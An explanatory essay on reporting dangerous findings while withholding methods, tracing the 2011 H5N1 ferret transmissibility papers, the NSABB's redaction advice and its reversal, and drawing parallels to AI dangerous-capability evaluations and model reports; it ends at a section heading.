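# Reporting a dangerous finding without the method: from the H5N1 papers to AI safety reports

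## What is being separated, and why would anyone separate it?

Researchers who discover that something dangerous is possible usually want to warn people, and they ordinarily do so by publishing a paper. But a scientific paper contains the method as well as the result, so the warning can also serve as instructions. One response is to publish the finding and withhold the method. Biologists, journal editors and governments have argued over this since the early 2000s, most publicly over two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011. Companies that test their artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities now face the same problem.

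In an early case from 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents published an experiment with a genetically altered mousepox virus. The virus killed a significant share of the mice, including immunized and genetically resistant ones. Rappert (2014) recounts in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* the worry that someone could use the published technique to make other poxviruses, including smallpox, deadlier.

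Different readers had different uses for that paper. An official who plans smallpox vaccination would want to know that a vaccine can fail in this way, and could start preparing without knowing which gene the scientists had used. Someone trying to build a weapon would want the gene. A virologist who doubted the result would want everything, because settling the doubt normally means repeating the experiment. Publishing the full paper helps all three, including the weapon builder. If the scientists publish nothing, they help none of these readers, and another laboratory could still stumble on the same result a year later. This is why someone would want to publish the warning without the method, if that can be done.

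### The parts of a report on a danger

A report of this kind has up to four parts. The *hazard claim* is the statement that a dangerous thing exists or can be done, including its severity and scope. Here, the claim is that a genetic change can make a poxvirus lethal to immunized animals. The *evidence* is whatever gives a reader reason to accept the claim, such as the number of mice in each group and how many died. The *technique* is the steps, materials, prompts or code a reader could use to produce the result. The *dangerous object* is the thing itself, such as a virus sample, a trained AI model or working attack code.

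Publishing a report doesn't normally release the object itself, but technique and object are harder to separate than they seem. Working code is text, so printing it gives readers the code itself. Biology has moved some way in the same direction. In 2002 scientists published the chemical synthesis of poliovirus, which means that having a virus's written sequence can be quite close to having the virus.

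Suppose a hobbyist finds a way to open a popular padlock in a few seconds without its key. She could film the lock opening with her hands out of view, but a sceptic would suspect that she had tampered with it. A more convincing test would be for the sceptic to buy ten padlocks from ten shops, pass them to her through a door, and get all ten back open and undamaged. He would then have very little reason to doubt that she can open them, even though he still wouldn't know how.

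| Part | In the padlock case | To believe | To defend | To attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard claim | Which model opens without a key, and how fast | Needed, as the thing to be believed | Enough for an owner, who can change the lock | Narrows the search |
| Evidence | Ten shop-bought locks returned open | Needed | Helps an owner judge whether a new lock is worth the money | May contain clues to the technique |
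| Technique | The tool and the movement of the hand | Convincing, but not required | Needed by the manufacturer, who has to fix the fault | Enough, with some skill |
| Dangerous object | A ready-made opening tool | Convincing, but not required | Useful for testing a repaired lock | Enough, with no skill |

The hobbyist can convince people that the lock is flawed largely without revealing how to attack it, but some of them need the technique to defend against an attack. An owner can act on the claim alone because switching to a different lock works whatever the fault is. The manufacturer's engineers need the technique to redesign the lock, and so does any rival firm that wants to find out whether its own locks share the weakness. The hobbyist can write privately to the manufacturer, but she can't easily do the same for rival firms she has never heard of.

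The scope of the claim causes a similar difficulty. A warning that some padlocks are faulty is useless unless it names the model, but the name also helps burglars choose which sheds to break into. Evidence also reveals something about the method. A competent locksmith who hears that the locks came back undamaged within a minute can rule out drilling and start guessing at the rest.

The padlock is also an easy case in one respect, because the hobbyist can repeat her demonstration for every sceptic without putting anyone at risk. A biologist can't breed a dangerous virus again for each person who doubts the first result, so if she withholds the technique, she has to find some other substitute for replication.

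### Dual-use research and information hazards

In arms control, "dual use" describes technology intended for civilian purposes that also has military uses. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) applies the term to biology, where techniques for studying life processes to improve health could also help a hostile government or individual make a new weapon. It gives the example that many of the methods for weakening a virus to make a live vaccine also have offensive applications. *Dual-use research* is research done for a legitimate purpose but with results that could also be used to cause harm.

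That term covers the research. The usual term for the risk in telling people about it is *information hazard*, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The restriction to true information excludes the damage that errors and lies do. Because the definition includes information that only might spread, an unpublished protocol on a poorly secured computer already counts. Calling a finding an information hazard does not establish that anyone should withhold it, since Bostrom catalogued harms and expressly declined to weigh them against the benefits of openness.

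Bostrom distinguishes several forms that harmful information can take. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs, and Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make a successful imitation more likely. An *attention hazard* can arise even when the ideas and data are already public. An adversary has to work out which of countless ways to do harm are worth his effort, and defenders who openly discuss their greatest vulnerability help him choose.

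*Redaction*, the removal of marked passages before release, can reduce only some of these types of hazard. Removing the technique reduces the data hazard, but the idea hazard remains because the hazard claim contains the idea, and the attention hazard remains because it comes with any warning that people notice. Visible secrecy may even make the attention hazard worse. Bostrom points out that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

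Anyone who withholds a technique is assuming that much of the danger comes from the details. That assumption is reasonable if the details took years of skilled work to find, but weak if a competent laboratory could work them out within weeks of reading the abstract.

### The Fink report and the NSABB

The H5N1 dispute of 2011 went through institutions that the United States had set up after the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores killed five people (Resnik 2024, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened a committee on the misuse of biotechnology through their working arm, the National Research Council. Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chaired the committee, which met between April 2002 and January 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use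 Biological Research*. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report.

The National Academies committee listed seven classes of experiment that it thought informed scientists should discuss before they were done. They include work that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen spread more easily or change the range of species it infects. The committee wanted experiments that had already been done to be discussed "before they are published in full detail", which leaves room for publishing them with less detail.

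The committee described a conflict over the methods section of a paper. Limiting what it contains would violate the norm that other scientists can challenge any experimental result, but printing everything could give important information to foreign weapons programmes or terrorist groups. The committee left the decision to scientists and journals, on a voluntary basis, and held that the government should use formal classification where it needed to control fundamental research. It refused to endorse an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" findings because it judged that vague labels would frighten researchers away from biodefence, which it considered a greater risk at the time than accidentally publishing something dangerous.

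The committee also wanted review to begin when a scientist proposes an experiment, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, the researchers may already have described the work to colleagues or presented early results at a conference. An editor who removes a method at that stage can't take back what people have heard.

By then, journals had begun to act on their own. Early in 2003 an informal group of 32 editors, most of them American, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed the potential benefit to society, but they seldom found any. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology sent only 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts to additional biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. Rappert attributes the low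 counts partly to how reviewers identify and describe security risks, and is doubtful that they simply show dangerous papers to be rare. Whatever the reason, editors had little practice in withholding a method when the H5N1 papers arrived.

The Fink committee's other lasting proposal was a national advisory board "for Biodefense", whose work could include advising on particular manuscripts when asked. The government created a somewhat different body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose *Charter* dates from 4 March 2004. Rappert presents the board as a direct result of the Fink report. NSABB's *Frequently Asked Questions* credits the report with an important contribution but says the executive branch had begun its own examination earlier.

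The NSABB has up to 25 voting members, from fields that include microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. One of its early tasks was to narrow the idea of dual use, which could cover nearly all life science. In 2007 it proposed the category of *dual-use research of concern*, meaning research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

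The board only advises federal departments, and it says it does not approve specific experiments. In 2011 it recommended that the two H5N1 papers be published without certain details, but the government, the journals and the authors were free to decide how far to follow that recommendation.

Policy has changed a good deal since then. The board's most recent charter on the website of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which staffs it, dates from April 2024 and runs for two years unless the government renews it. In July 2026 the White House science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for the research it places in the highest-risk areas. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, describes it as the replacement for the 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern. A funding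 ban applies before there is a result to report, so it doesn't help someone who already has a dangerous finding, whether from permitted work, from privately funded work or by accident.

### The same parts in a report on an AI model

The board's remit has since expanded to include AI. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists a charge to find ways to measure how able and how inclined AI models are to assist with specific dual-use biology tasks, and to communicate research results responsibly.

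A test of this sort, called a *dangerous capability evaluation*, measures whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Testers often replace the harmful act with a *proxy task*, a harmless task that requires the same skills. They also have to draw out the model's best performance with prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, a process called *elicitation*. Some evaluations compare people who have access to the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. The difference in performance between the groups is the model's *uplift*. Developers publish the results in a *model report*, also called a system card, often on the day they release the model.

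AI safety reports have the same four parts. The hazard claim might be that a model gives novices substantial uplift on some class of tasks. The evidence is the scores and comparison groups. The technique includes the testers' prompts and tools, and in some cases the model's answers, which may themselves be instructions. The dangerous object is the model. An outside reader is often in a worse position than the sceptic with his ten padlocks, because a developer may announce a finding about a model that nobody outside the company can obtain. For both viruses and AI models, the question is when an author can leave out the technique and still give readers a hazard claim that they have good reason to believe and can use.

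## What did the US biosecurity board ask two journals to leave out in 2011?

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people, but 340 of the 577 human cases that laboratories had confirmed by January 2012 were fatal, according to Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012). The virus did not pass easily from person to person, and experts disagreed about whether it ever would. Some thought the risk was low, partly because other types of flu had caused all the known pandemics. A panel on research priorities convened by the NIH in 2006 called for experiments on how bird flu might evolve to spread between people. The NIH then funded several such projects, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012), and two of them led to the papers that reached the NSABB in 2011.

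### Two viruses that spread between ferrets

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other. Both groups worked with ferrets, which flu researchers consider the best animal stand-in for humans. Each group produced a virus that carried the H5 surface protein of bird flu and travelled through the air from infected ferrets to healthy ones. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals.

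The two viruses were quite different. Fouchier's was a form of H5N1, and the board understood that it had remained highly pathogenic, although how deadly it was to ferrets was disputed in the following months. Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and the H1N1 virus behind the 2009 pandemic. It killed none of the infected ferrets and was no more deadly to them than the 2009 virus, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Kawaoka authors commentary on flu research*, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it.

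Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that Fouchier's virus was also sensitive to antivirals and to some candidate vaccines. He didn't explain how anyone had tested this, as CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) points out. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the NSABB.)

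### From Malta to the announcement

Fouchier announced his result before publishing it, in a keynote lecture at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. He described the data but left out some of the detail. The press took up the story. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, a later account of the controversy, quotes him as calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". At about the same time, his group submitted its paper to *Science*. Kawaoka's group sent its paper to *Nature*.

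On 12 October eight members of the NSABB began receiving the two manuscripts by courier, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, was at first very uncomfortable with redaction, which he saw as a slippery slope. He told Scientific American that he changed his mind when the evidence convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat.

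The board decided on 21 November. On 30 November it verbally asked *Science* to delete the details, and the next day it delivered the written recommendation, according to Bionity's *NSABB recommends Science to publish only an abbreviated version of a H5N1 research report*. The NIH made the recommendation public on 20 December.

The board had never before asked a journal to hold back part of a paper. In 2005 it had reviewed two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which killed more than 20 million people. It asked only that the authors explain the public health benefits, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* (2012).

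### What was to stay and what was to go

The board asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out "the methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments", according to the NIH announcement included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board's own wording, which Zimmer quotes in *Should the new flu stay secret?*, also lists mutation data among the things to remove. The board also wanted the papers to explain more fully why anyone would do this research.

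| Content of the papers | What the board recommended |
|---|---|
| The general conclusion that the virus can come to spread between mammals | Publish |
| Experimental methods and details that would allow replication | Remove from the public version |
| Data on the specific mutations | Remove from the public version |
| The goals of the research and its benefits to public health | Add |
| The measures that protected laboratory workers and the public | Add |

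The redaction would have kept the claim of hazard but removed much of the evidence for it along with the technique. A list of mutations is part of the technique, but it is also evidence, because a virologist can judge whether those changes could plausibly affect how a virus spreads. *The H5N1 Manuscript Redaction Controversy* (Casadevall and Shenk, 2012) describes the redaction as covering data that would let someone repeat the experiments or synthesize the virus from scratch, so the list also comes close to being the dangerous object itself. Without it, readers of the public version would have had little to check the striking conclusion against.

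The board intended some people to see the withheld material. The NIH said the government was working on a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them to protect public health. No such system existed yet, and Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, said it was "not our job" to work out how to distribute the information.

Both editors reserved judgement until they could see how the system would work. Alberts wanted a written, transparent plan for giving the omitted information to every responsible scientist who asked for it. Fouchier's group disagreed with the recommendation but, according to his colleague Albert Osterhaus, had "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. The group had already sent *Science* a new version by the time of the announcement.

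### The board's argument

Twenty-two members of the board explained themselves in a commentary on 31 January 2012, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council also reprint. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If H5N1 came to spread between people and stayed as deadly as it is now, it could cause a catastrophic pandemic.
2. The experiments show that such a virus can come to spread between mammals, and the full papers would help some person, organization or government to make a similar one for harmful purposes.
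3. The basic result is enough to alert the world to the threat and let it begin preparing, so the benefit of also publishing the details is smaller than the harm.
4. Scientists have a primary responsibility to do no harm, and here it outweighs the custom of publishing methods that others can repeat.
5. The journals should therefore publish the basic result without the methods or details.

The commentary calls the potential harm unusually large but doesn't estimate how likely anyone was to cause it. Casadevall and Thomas Shenk doubted that anyone could settle such questions in time to help. Nobody knew whether infectivity in ferrets carried over to humans, or how useful the mutation data was to health agencies or to terrorists. They wrote that many of the arguments on both sides were therefore largely opinion and conjecture. Casadevall was writing as editor of the journal *mBio*, which published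 articles for and against the board's advice.

### How dangerous were the viruses to people?

Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, objected that the board assumed results in ferrets predict what happens in humans. A virus that adapts to a different animal can become milder in people, and scientists produced vaccines against yellow fever and polio this way, as Swazo (2013) recounts in *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Peter Palese, another virologist, thought the reported death rate for H5N1 was too high, because the official count includes people sick enough to reach hospital and misses those with no symptoms. Osterholm and a co-author replied that studies of blood antibodies were consistent with a death rate of 30 to 80 percent.

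Racaniello's argument shows only that the ferret viruses might be mild in humans, and nobody could test this on people. Keim admitted to CIDRAP that the board didn't know exactly how dangerous the results were, but said they were heading in a very dangerous direction.

Redacting Kawaoka's paper was harder for the board to justify, since his virus had killed no ferrets. Keim explained the board's reasons in a separate interview with *Nature*, according to Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*. The commentary's argument also covers this case, because it is about what readers could learn from the details, and they could learn how an H5 virus came to spread through the air whether or not that virus was lethal.

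### Would the details help an attacker?

Fouchier's group denied that its paper contained a recipe for a weapon. The group wrote that it had used only methods and information freely available in the scientific literature. It added that other virologists could do similar experiments without the paper because the logic was fairly obvious. Kawaoka also argued that enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus of this type.

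If they were right, redaction would hinder an attacker very little. But Casadevall had supported redaction because the work was easy to repeat, and he didn't want to "put a recipe out there". The disagreement is about how much time and skill the details save, and neither Fouchier's article nor the board's commentary gives an estimate.

Another objection was that the information was already out. Alberts pointed out in his statement that Fouchier had described his work at the September conference and afterwards to journalists. The lecture had released the hazard claim, but the board wanted that to be public anyway. Fouchier had held back some of the detail, so there was still something to redact.

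Other scientists told the press that the details would leak sooner or later. Keim agreed, pointing out that even the details of nuclear bombs had got out, but said he hoped a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. On this view, redaction only has to work for a few years. He also rejected the word "censorship" and called the recommendation a request to postpone publication, although the NIH didn't say in its announcement when the full papers could appear.

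Critics also thought the threat from terrorists was speculative. In his virology.ws post *N.Y. Times: H5N1 ferret research should not have been done*, Racaniello asked for a discussion based on scientific fact instead of "doomsday scenarios". Fouchier and his co-authors wrote that "nature itself should be considered the prime bioterrorist", because viruses that spread naturally from animals have killed many millions of people.

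The history of bioterrorism gives the sceptics some support. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) cites Jonathan Suk of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, who, with colleagues, argued that low-tech threats deserve more attention. In the only known case of a terrorist group using a biological agent in the United States, a cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The more ambitious Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but failed.

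Keim accepted that terrorists were unlikely to use the modified virus. According to Swazo, he worried that a released virus could start evolving towards a pandemic even if it didn't cause one at once, and the 2009 outbreak had shown that nobody could contain a flu pandemic once it began. The board's case therefore rested on a small chance of an enormous loss. A few failed or clumsy attacks in the past are weak evidence against such a risk, but they also give the board little evidence for it.

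### Who else needed the details?

The critics had a stronger argument against the claim that the basic result was enough. Scientists who monitor bird flu read the genetic sequences of viruses collected from poultry and wild birds. If they know which mutations matter, they can raise the alarm when those mutations appear, and officials can respond with more aggressive control measures. They can't learn what to look for from a general warning that H5N1 might become airborne. Kawaoka added that some of the mutations had already appeared in viruses circulating in certain countries.

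People who develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests had a similar need. Fouchier and colleagues pointed out that developers were testing their products on strains that might differ from the one that eventually caused a pandemic. For example, Racaniello said, changes in a viral protein that help the virus spread could also alter its sensitivity to drugs. Fouchier's group also claimed that, according to published papers, some laboratories were working with H5N1 viruses that might be only a few mutations away from spreading through the air. Scientists there could create a dangerous variant without realizing it, and they couldn't learn from a redacted paper which changes to avoid.

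The board proposed controlled access, meaning that people who needed the details would get them privately. But many people needed them. Fouchier's group thought the list should include the public health services of 16 countries and territories with recent H5N1 infections, from Egypt to Indonesia. It also wanted to add the reference laboratories of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's food and agriculture agency, companies that make vaccines or drugs, and many research laboratories. Details shared that widely probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long. Leaving people off the list would have been risky too, because the countries with the most outbreaks are where a natural pandemic is most likely to begin.

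The request also raised a diplomatic problem. In May 2011, after four years of negotiation, WHO members had adopted a framework under which countries share flu viruses and receive vaccines and other benefits in return. The WHO warned on 30 December that the H5N1 research must not undermine it. Fouchier's group argued that withholding results from the countries that supply viruses would be a major step backward. Kawaoka expected that making researchers apply one by one for the details would create a huge administrative burden and slow the response to a new outbreak. Palese opposed controlled access altogether in *Don't censor life-saving science* (2012).

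Some experts who agreed with the board still wanted the mutations to be shared fairly widely. *Nature* printed short comments by ten people in *The fight over flu* (2012), including Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist at the University of Hong Kong, in the city where H5N1 first caused a human outbreak. Yuen supported removing the key details from the papers to allow time to stockpile drugs and vaccines. He also thought the director of every public health laboratory in the WHO's surveillance network should know the mutations, after signing a confidentiality agreement.

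John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, proposed that the WHO should run the system. Approved experts would read the full papers only on a screen, and a database would record who had seen them. He and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario in 2007, and he said they had told the NSABB, without effect, that the government would need such a system. The board's claim that redaction would keep most of the benefits depended on a system like this, but the government was still trying to design one after the board made its recommendation.

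### Caution, and who should decide

Osterholm defended caution because publication can't be undone, and repeatedly said that "you can't unring a bell". A journal that withholds a method can still print it a year later, which is a good reason to wait if the delay does little harm. The critics thought it could do a lot of harm, because a natural pandemic might begin while surveillance laboratories were still applying for the mutation data.

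Fouchier and his co-authors doubted that the two camps could agree, because they believed that biosecurity experts tolerate almost no risk, while specialists in infectious disease will accept some extra risk for a large benefit to public health. Racaniello argued in *Science Should Be in the Public Domain* that the recommendation would set a precedent and make it easier to impose highly restrictive rules on research.

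Fouchier and Osterhaus also questioned whether one country should dominate a decision that affected the whole world, particularly when most of the human deaths had occurred in Asia and the Middle East. The board largely agreed. Its commentary called for a rapid international discussion, and Osterholm had said in December that the entire life science community should take part.

### The pause of January 2012

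Redaction could only limit what other people learned from the papers. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories still had the viruses, and the board had learned during its review that more work on H5N1 transmissibility was close to publication. The board discussed asking scientists to stop publicizing such results for a while.

Some people were more worried about accidents than about terrorists. Resnik reports that the board had also considered the danger of accidents if other laboratories repeated the experiments, but at first only as a secondary concern. Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester, in *The fight over flu*, thought an accidental release much more likely than a deliberate one. They counted three documented escapes of highly contagious pathogens in a little over 300 laboratory-years of work since 2003, or about a 1 percent chance per laboratory per year. With 42 laboratories, the chance of at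 least one escape in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴², or about 34 percent. The estimate is rough, since all three escapes involved the SARS virus and the calculation treats every laboratory as equally careful.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that makes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals. The pause also covered any experiment with H5N1 viruses already known to spread between ferrets. It went further than the limit on communication that the board had discussed, because it stopped laboratory work. The NIH and other US agencies that conduct or fund such work said they would observe it too.

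Keim compared the moment to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had paused work on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming it. The flu researchers had likewise hoped to use their 60-day pause for an international discussion of how to do the experiments safely and how to report them. They extended the pause, and according to Rappert it lasted a year, continuing well after the board reversed its advice on the two papers in March 2012.

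## Why were both papers published in full after all?

The board's advice of December 2011 depended on a private channel for sharing the methods and mutation data with people who needed them. In February 2012 the WHO invited 22 people to Geneva for two days to decide, among other things, whether such a channel was practical. The participants included Fouchier, Kawaoka, Keim, editors from both journals, officials from the US institute that had funded the research, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both papers in full and in redacted form under strict security.

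The WHO's report of the meeting, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprint, lists the problems with giving the redacted details only to approved recipients. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, which organization ran the scheme and how to send the details securely, and the recipients would have to keep them confidential. No such system existed, and the group didn't think anyone could set one up in time. Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the two laboratories had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

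These objections have different consequences. If the only problem was the lack of an access system, governments could build one before the next case. But if experts could fill in the gaps themselves, even a perfect access system would protect very little.

The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because health agencies urgently needed the results. It preferred full disclosure on public health grounds, but first wanted a plan for explaining the work to the public and a review of the safety and security questions.

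Keim and Anthony Fauci, who headed the US institute that had funded the work, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). But they agreed with everyone else that nobody could set up a redaction system quickly. Their position was consistent, because a journal that can't publish a redacted paper can still choose not to publish it at all. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that participants in the meeting were likely to oppose restrictions because so many of them were scientists and the WHO had a fragile virus-sharing agreement to protect. That may explain the preference for publishing, but it doesn't explain well why the two opponents of full publication also agreed that redaction wasn't practical in the short term.

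### Why the law made selective sharing difficult

US policy left little room between publishing results openly and classifying them. Under NSDD-189, a presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should be widely available, and the government should classify them in the rare case where it has to restrict access. Classification is the only way the federal government bars such results from publication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The board wanted to withhold the details from the public but share them with flu laboratories in Asia and the Middle East.

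Export-control law was a more direct obstacle. It restricts sending abroad goods and information that someone could use for weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on how these laws affect science, explained in WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the exemption lasts only as long as researchers share their results openly. When the two groups reluctantly agreed to limit who could see their data, they lost the exemption, and both US and Dutch controls began to apply. Restricting the papers therefore made it harder to share the details with the people who were supposed to receive them.

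The effect was visible when the NSABB met again in March. Foreign experts could read the new versions of the papers only under special export licences from the US and Dutch governments, and only as paper copies, which they had to return. Licensing a few experts in one room was manageable, but the access system would have had to serve health agencies, laboratories and companies in at least 16 countries and territories, if Fouchier's list was right, and to handle new requests as they came in.

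Freedom-of-information law may also have been an obstacle. A US agency generally has to release its records on request unless an exemption covers them, so it might have had to release an unclassified file of the withheld methods. But neither the board in its March findings nor the NIH director in an April statement gave this as a reason. The board referred only to complex questions, "many of them legal issues", and the WHO group to the complexity of national and international legislation. Export control is therefore the legal obstacle with good evidence behind it.

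Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that in 2011 the government had led members to understand that there would be a way to share the details with people who needed them. The following March, officials told the board that legal and security obstacles made this impossible.

### The votes of 29 and 30 March

The board had more information when it met in closed session than it had in the autumn. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their manuscripts and came to discuss them. The members also saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

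NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons of both sides. They differed mainly over Fouchier's paper.

| Issue | The majority | The minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the details soon? | No. The described mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets | Yes, for Fouchier's paper. His viruses spread between ferrets and appeared as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain they came from |
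| Would the mutation data help surveillance? | It might improve surveillance, risk assessment and the choice of vaccine strains | Not soon. Viruses in nature might evolve differently, and attention to these mutations could distract from more important ones |
| What would withholding cost? | It could damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to arrive fully in the near term |

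Oddly, two groups of experts read the same manuscript and disagreed about whether the virus was highly pathogenic. The design of the experiments partly explains the disagreement. The WHO group had noted that both studies were designed to show that something was possible, not to establish how pathogenic or transmissible the new viruses were. The Congressional Research Service's account supports the majority's view. It describes Fouchier's virus as less transmissible than seasonal flu and less severe in its effects, and adds that ferrets previously exposed to seasonal flu were immune to it.

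In March the majority also applied a demanding test for withholding anything. The board supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. In January its members had argued that the details would help someone develop a similar virus, without saying how soon, so a paper restricted on that reasoning could easily qualify for full publication under the March test.

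The majority still advised against adding any information to Fouchier's paper that would let a reader construct a highly pathogenic H5N1 virus able to spread between mammals through the air. It also expected that researchers would very soon produce findings that should go only to people with a legitimate need for them. It urged the government to build a system for sharing such findings quickly, and the minority agreed with that recommendation.

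The health secretary and Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, accepted the board's advice in April. Collins (2012) explained in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information was directly useful for flu surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse.

### The complaint that the meeting was one-sided

Michael Osterholm had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter, and the next day CIDRAP News, which Osterholm publishes, reported on it in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He said he did not suspect a sinister motive, but thought officials had wanted a way out of their dilemma more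 than a careful weighing of risks and benefits.

Osterholm's main objection was about who had advised the board. The members had relied on scientists who did similar research, and had a stake in the decision, to judge whether people without great skill or resources could repeat the experiments. They had heard from nobody who worked on the front line of H5N1 surveillance, although surveillance was a main argument for publishing. Osterholm said experts at the UN's food and agriculture agency and elsewhere had told him the data would change little in affected countries without major new resources. He also called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended. It had not covered irresponsible researchers who might repeat the work without proper precautions.

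Osterholm also disclosed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further mutation, absent from the manuscript, that let the virus spread between ferrets. Publishing that result could raise the same problem again, and Osterholm accused officials of having "kicked the can down the road". Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm had made very valid points.

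CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes Patterson's point-by-point reply of 25 April. She wrote that the agenda was meant only to produce a rigorous discussion, and that Osterholm had received a draft on 21 March and had not commented on it. She said that an official from the US agriculture department and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance and control, and that many members had found the security briefing thorough. She also said that the NIH had received no suggestions from Osterholm about other experts to invite. But according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, Osterholm's letter said that he had recommended several people and the NIH had not invited them.

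Patterson had a good answer on procedure, because a member who sees an agenda in advance can object to it. Her answer on independence was weaker, because she argued that the board's own members were impartial experts, while Osterholm's complaint was about the interests of the additional flu specialists the NIH had brought in to inform them. None of this casts doubt on the vote to publish Kawaoka's paper, which Osterholm supported.

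### The Dutch export licence

*Nature* could now publish Kawaoka's paper, but Fouchier's was still held up because his laboratory was in Rotterdam and the Dutch government had not lifted its own restrictions. The government was relying on European export-control legislation, according to Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014). At a meeting in London in early April, Fouchier apologized for being unable to discuss his work in detail.

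The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export. Fouchier told NPR that *Science* would have a constitutional right to print the revised paper once he formally submitted it, so the Dutch authorities wanted to stop it before then. He and his lawyers believed that the work was exempt as basic scientific research, but he applied for a licence in April, and the government granted it. The papers came out in May and June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

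Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence to send his paper to a foreign journal. A district court in Haarlem sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 the appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether virologists need a licence for such papers.

A US board had spent months on its advice but had no legal power to make the journals follow it. Yet a government that had funded neither study could hold up one of the papers with a licensing rule. That rule could stop a manuscript from leaving the country, but it offered no way to publish the conclusions and share the rest with those who needed it.

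### Was the danger smaller, the benefit larger or redaction unworkable?

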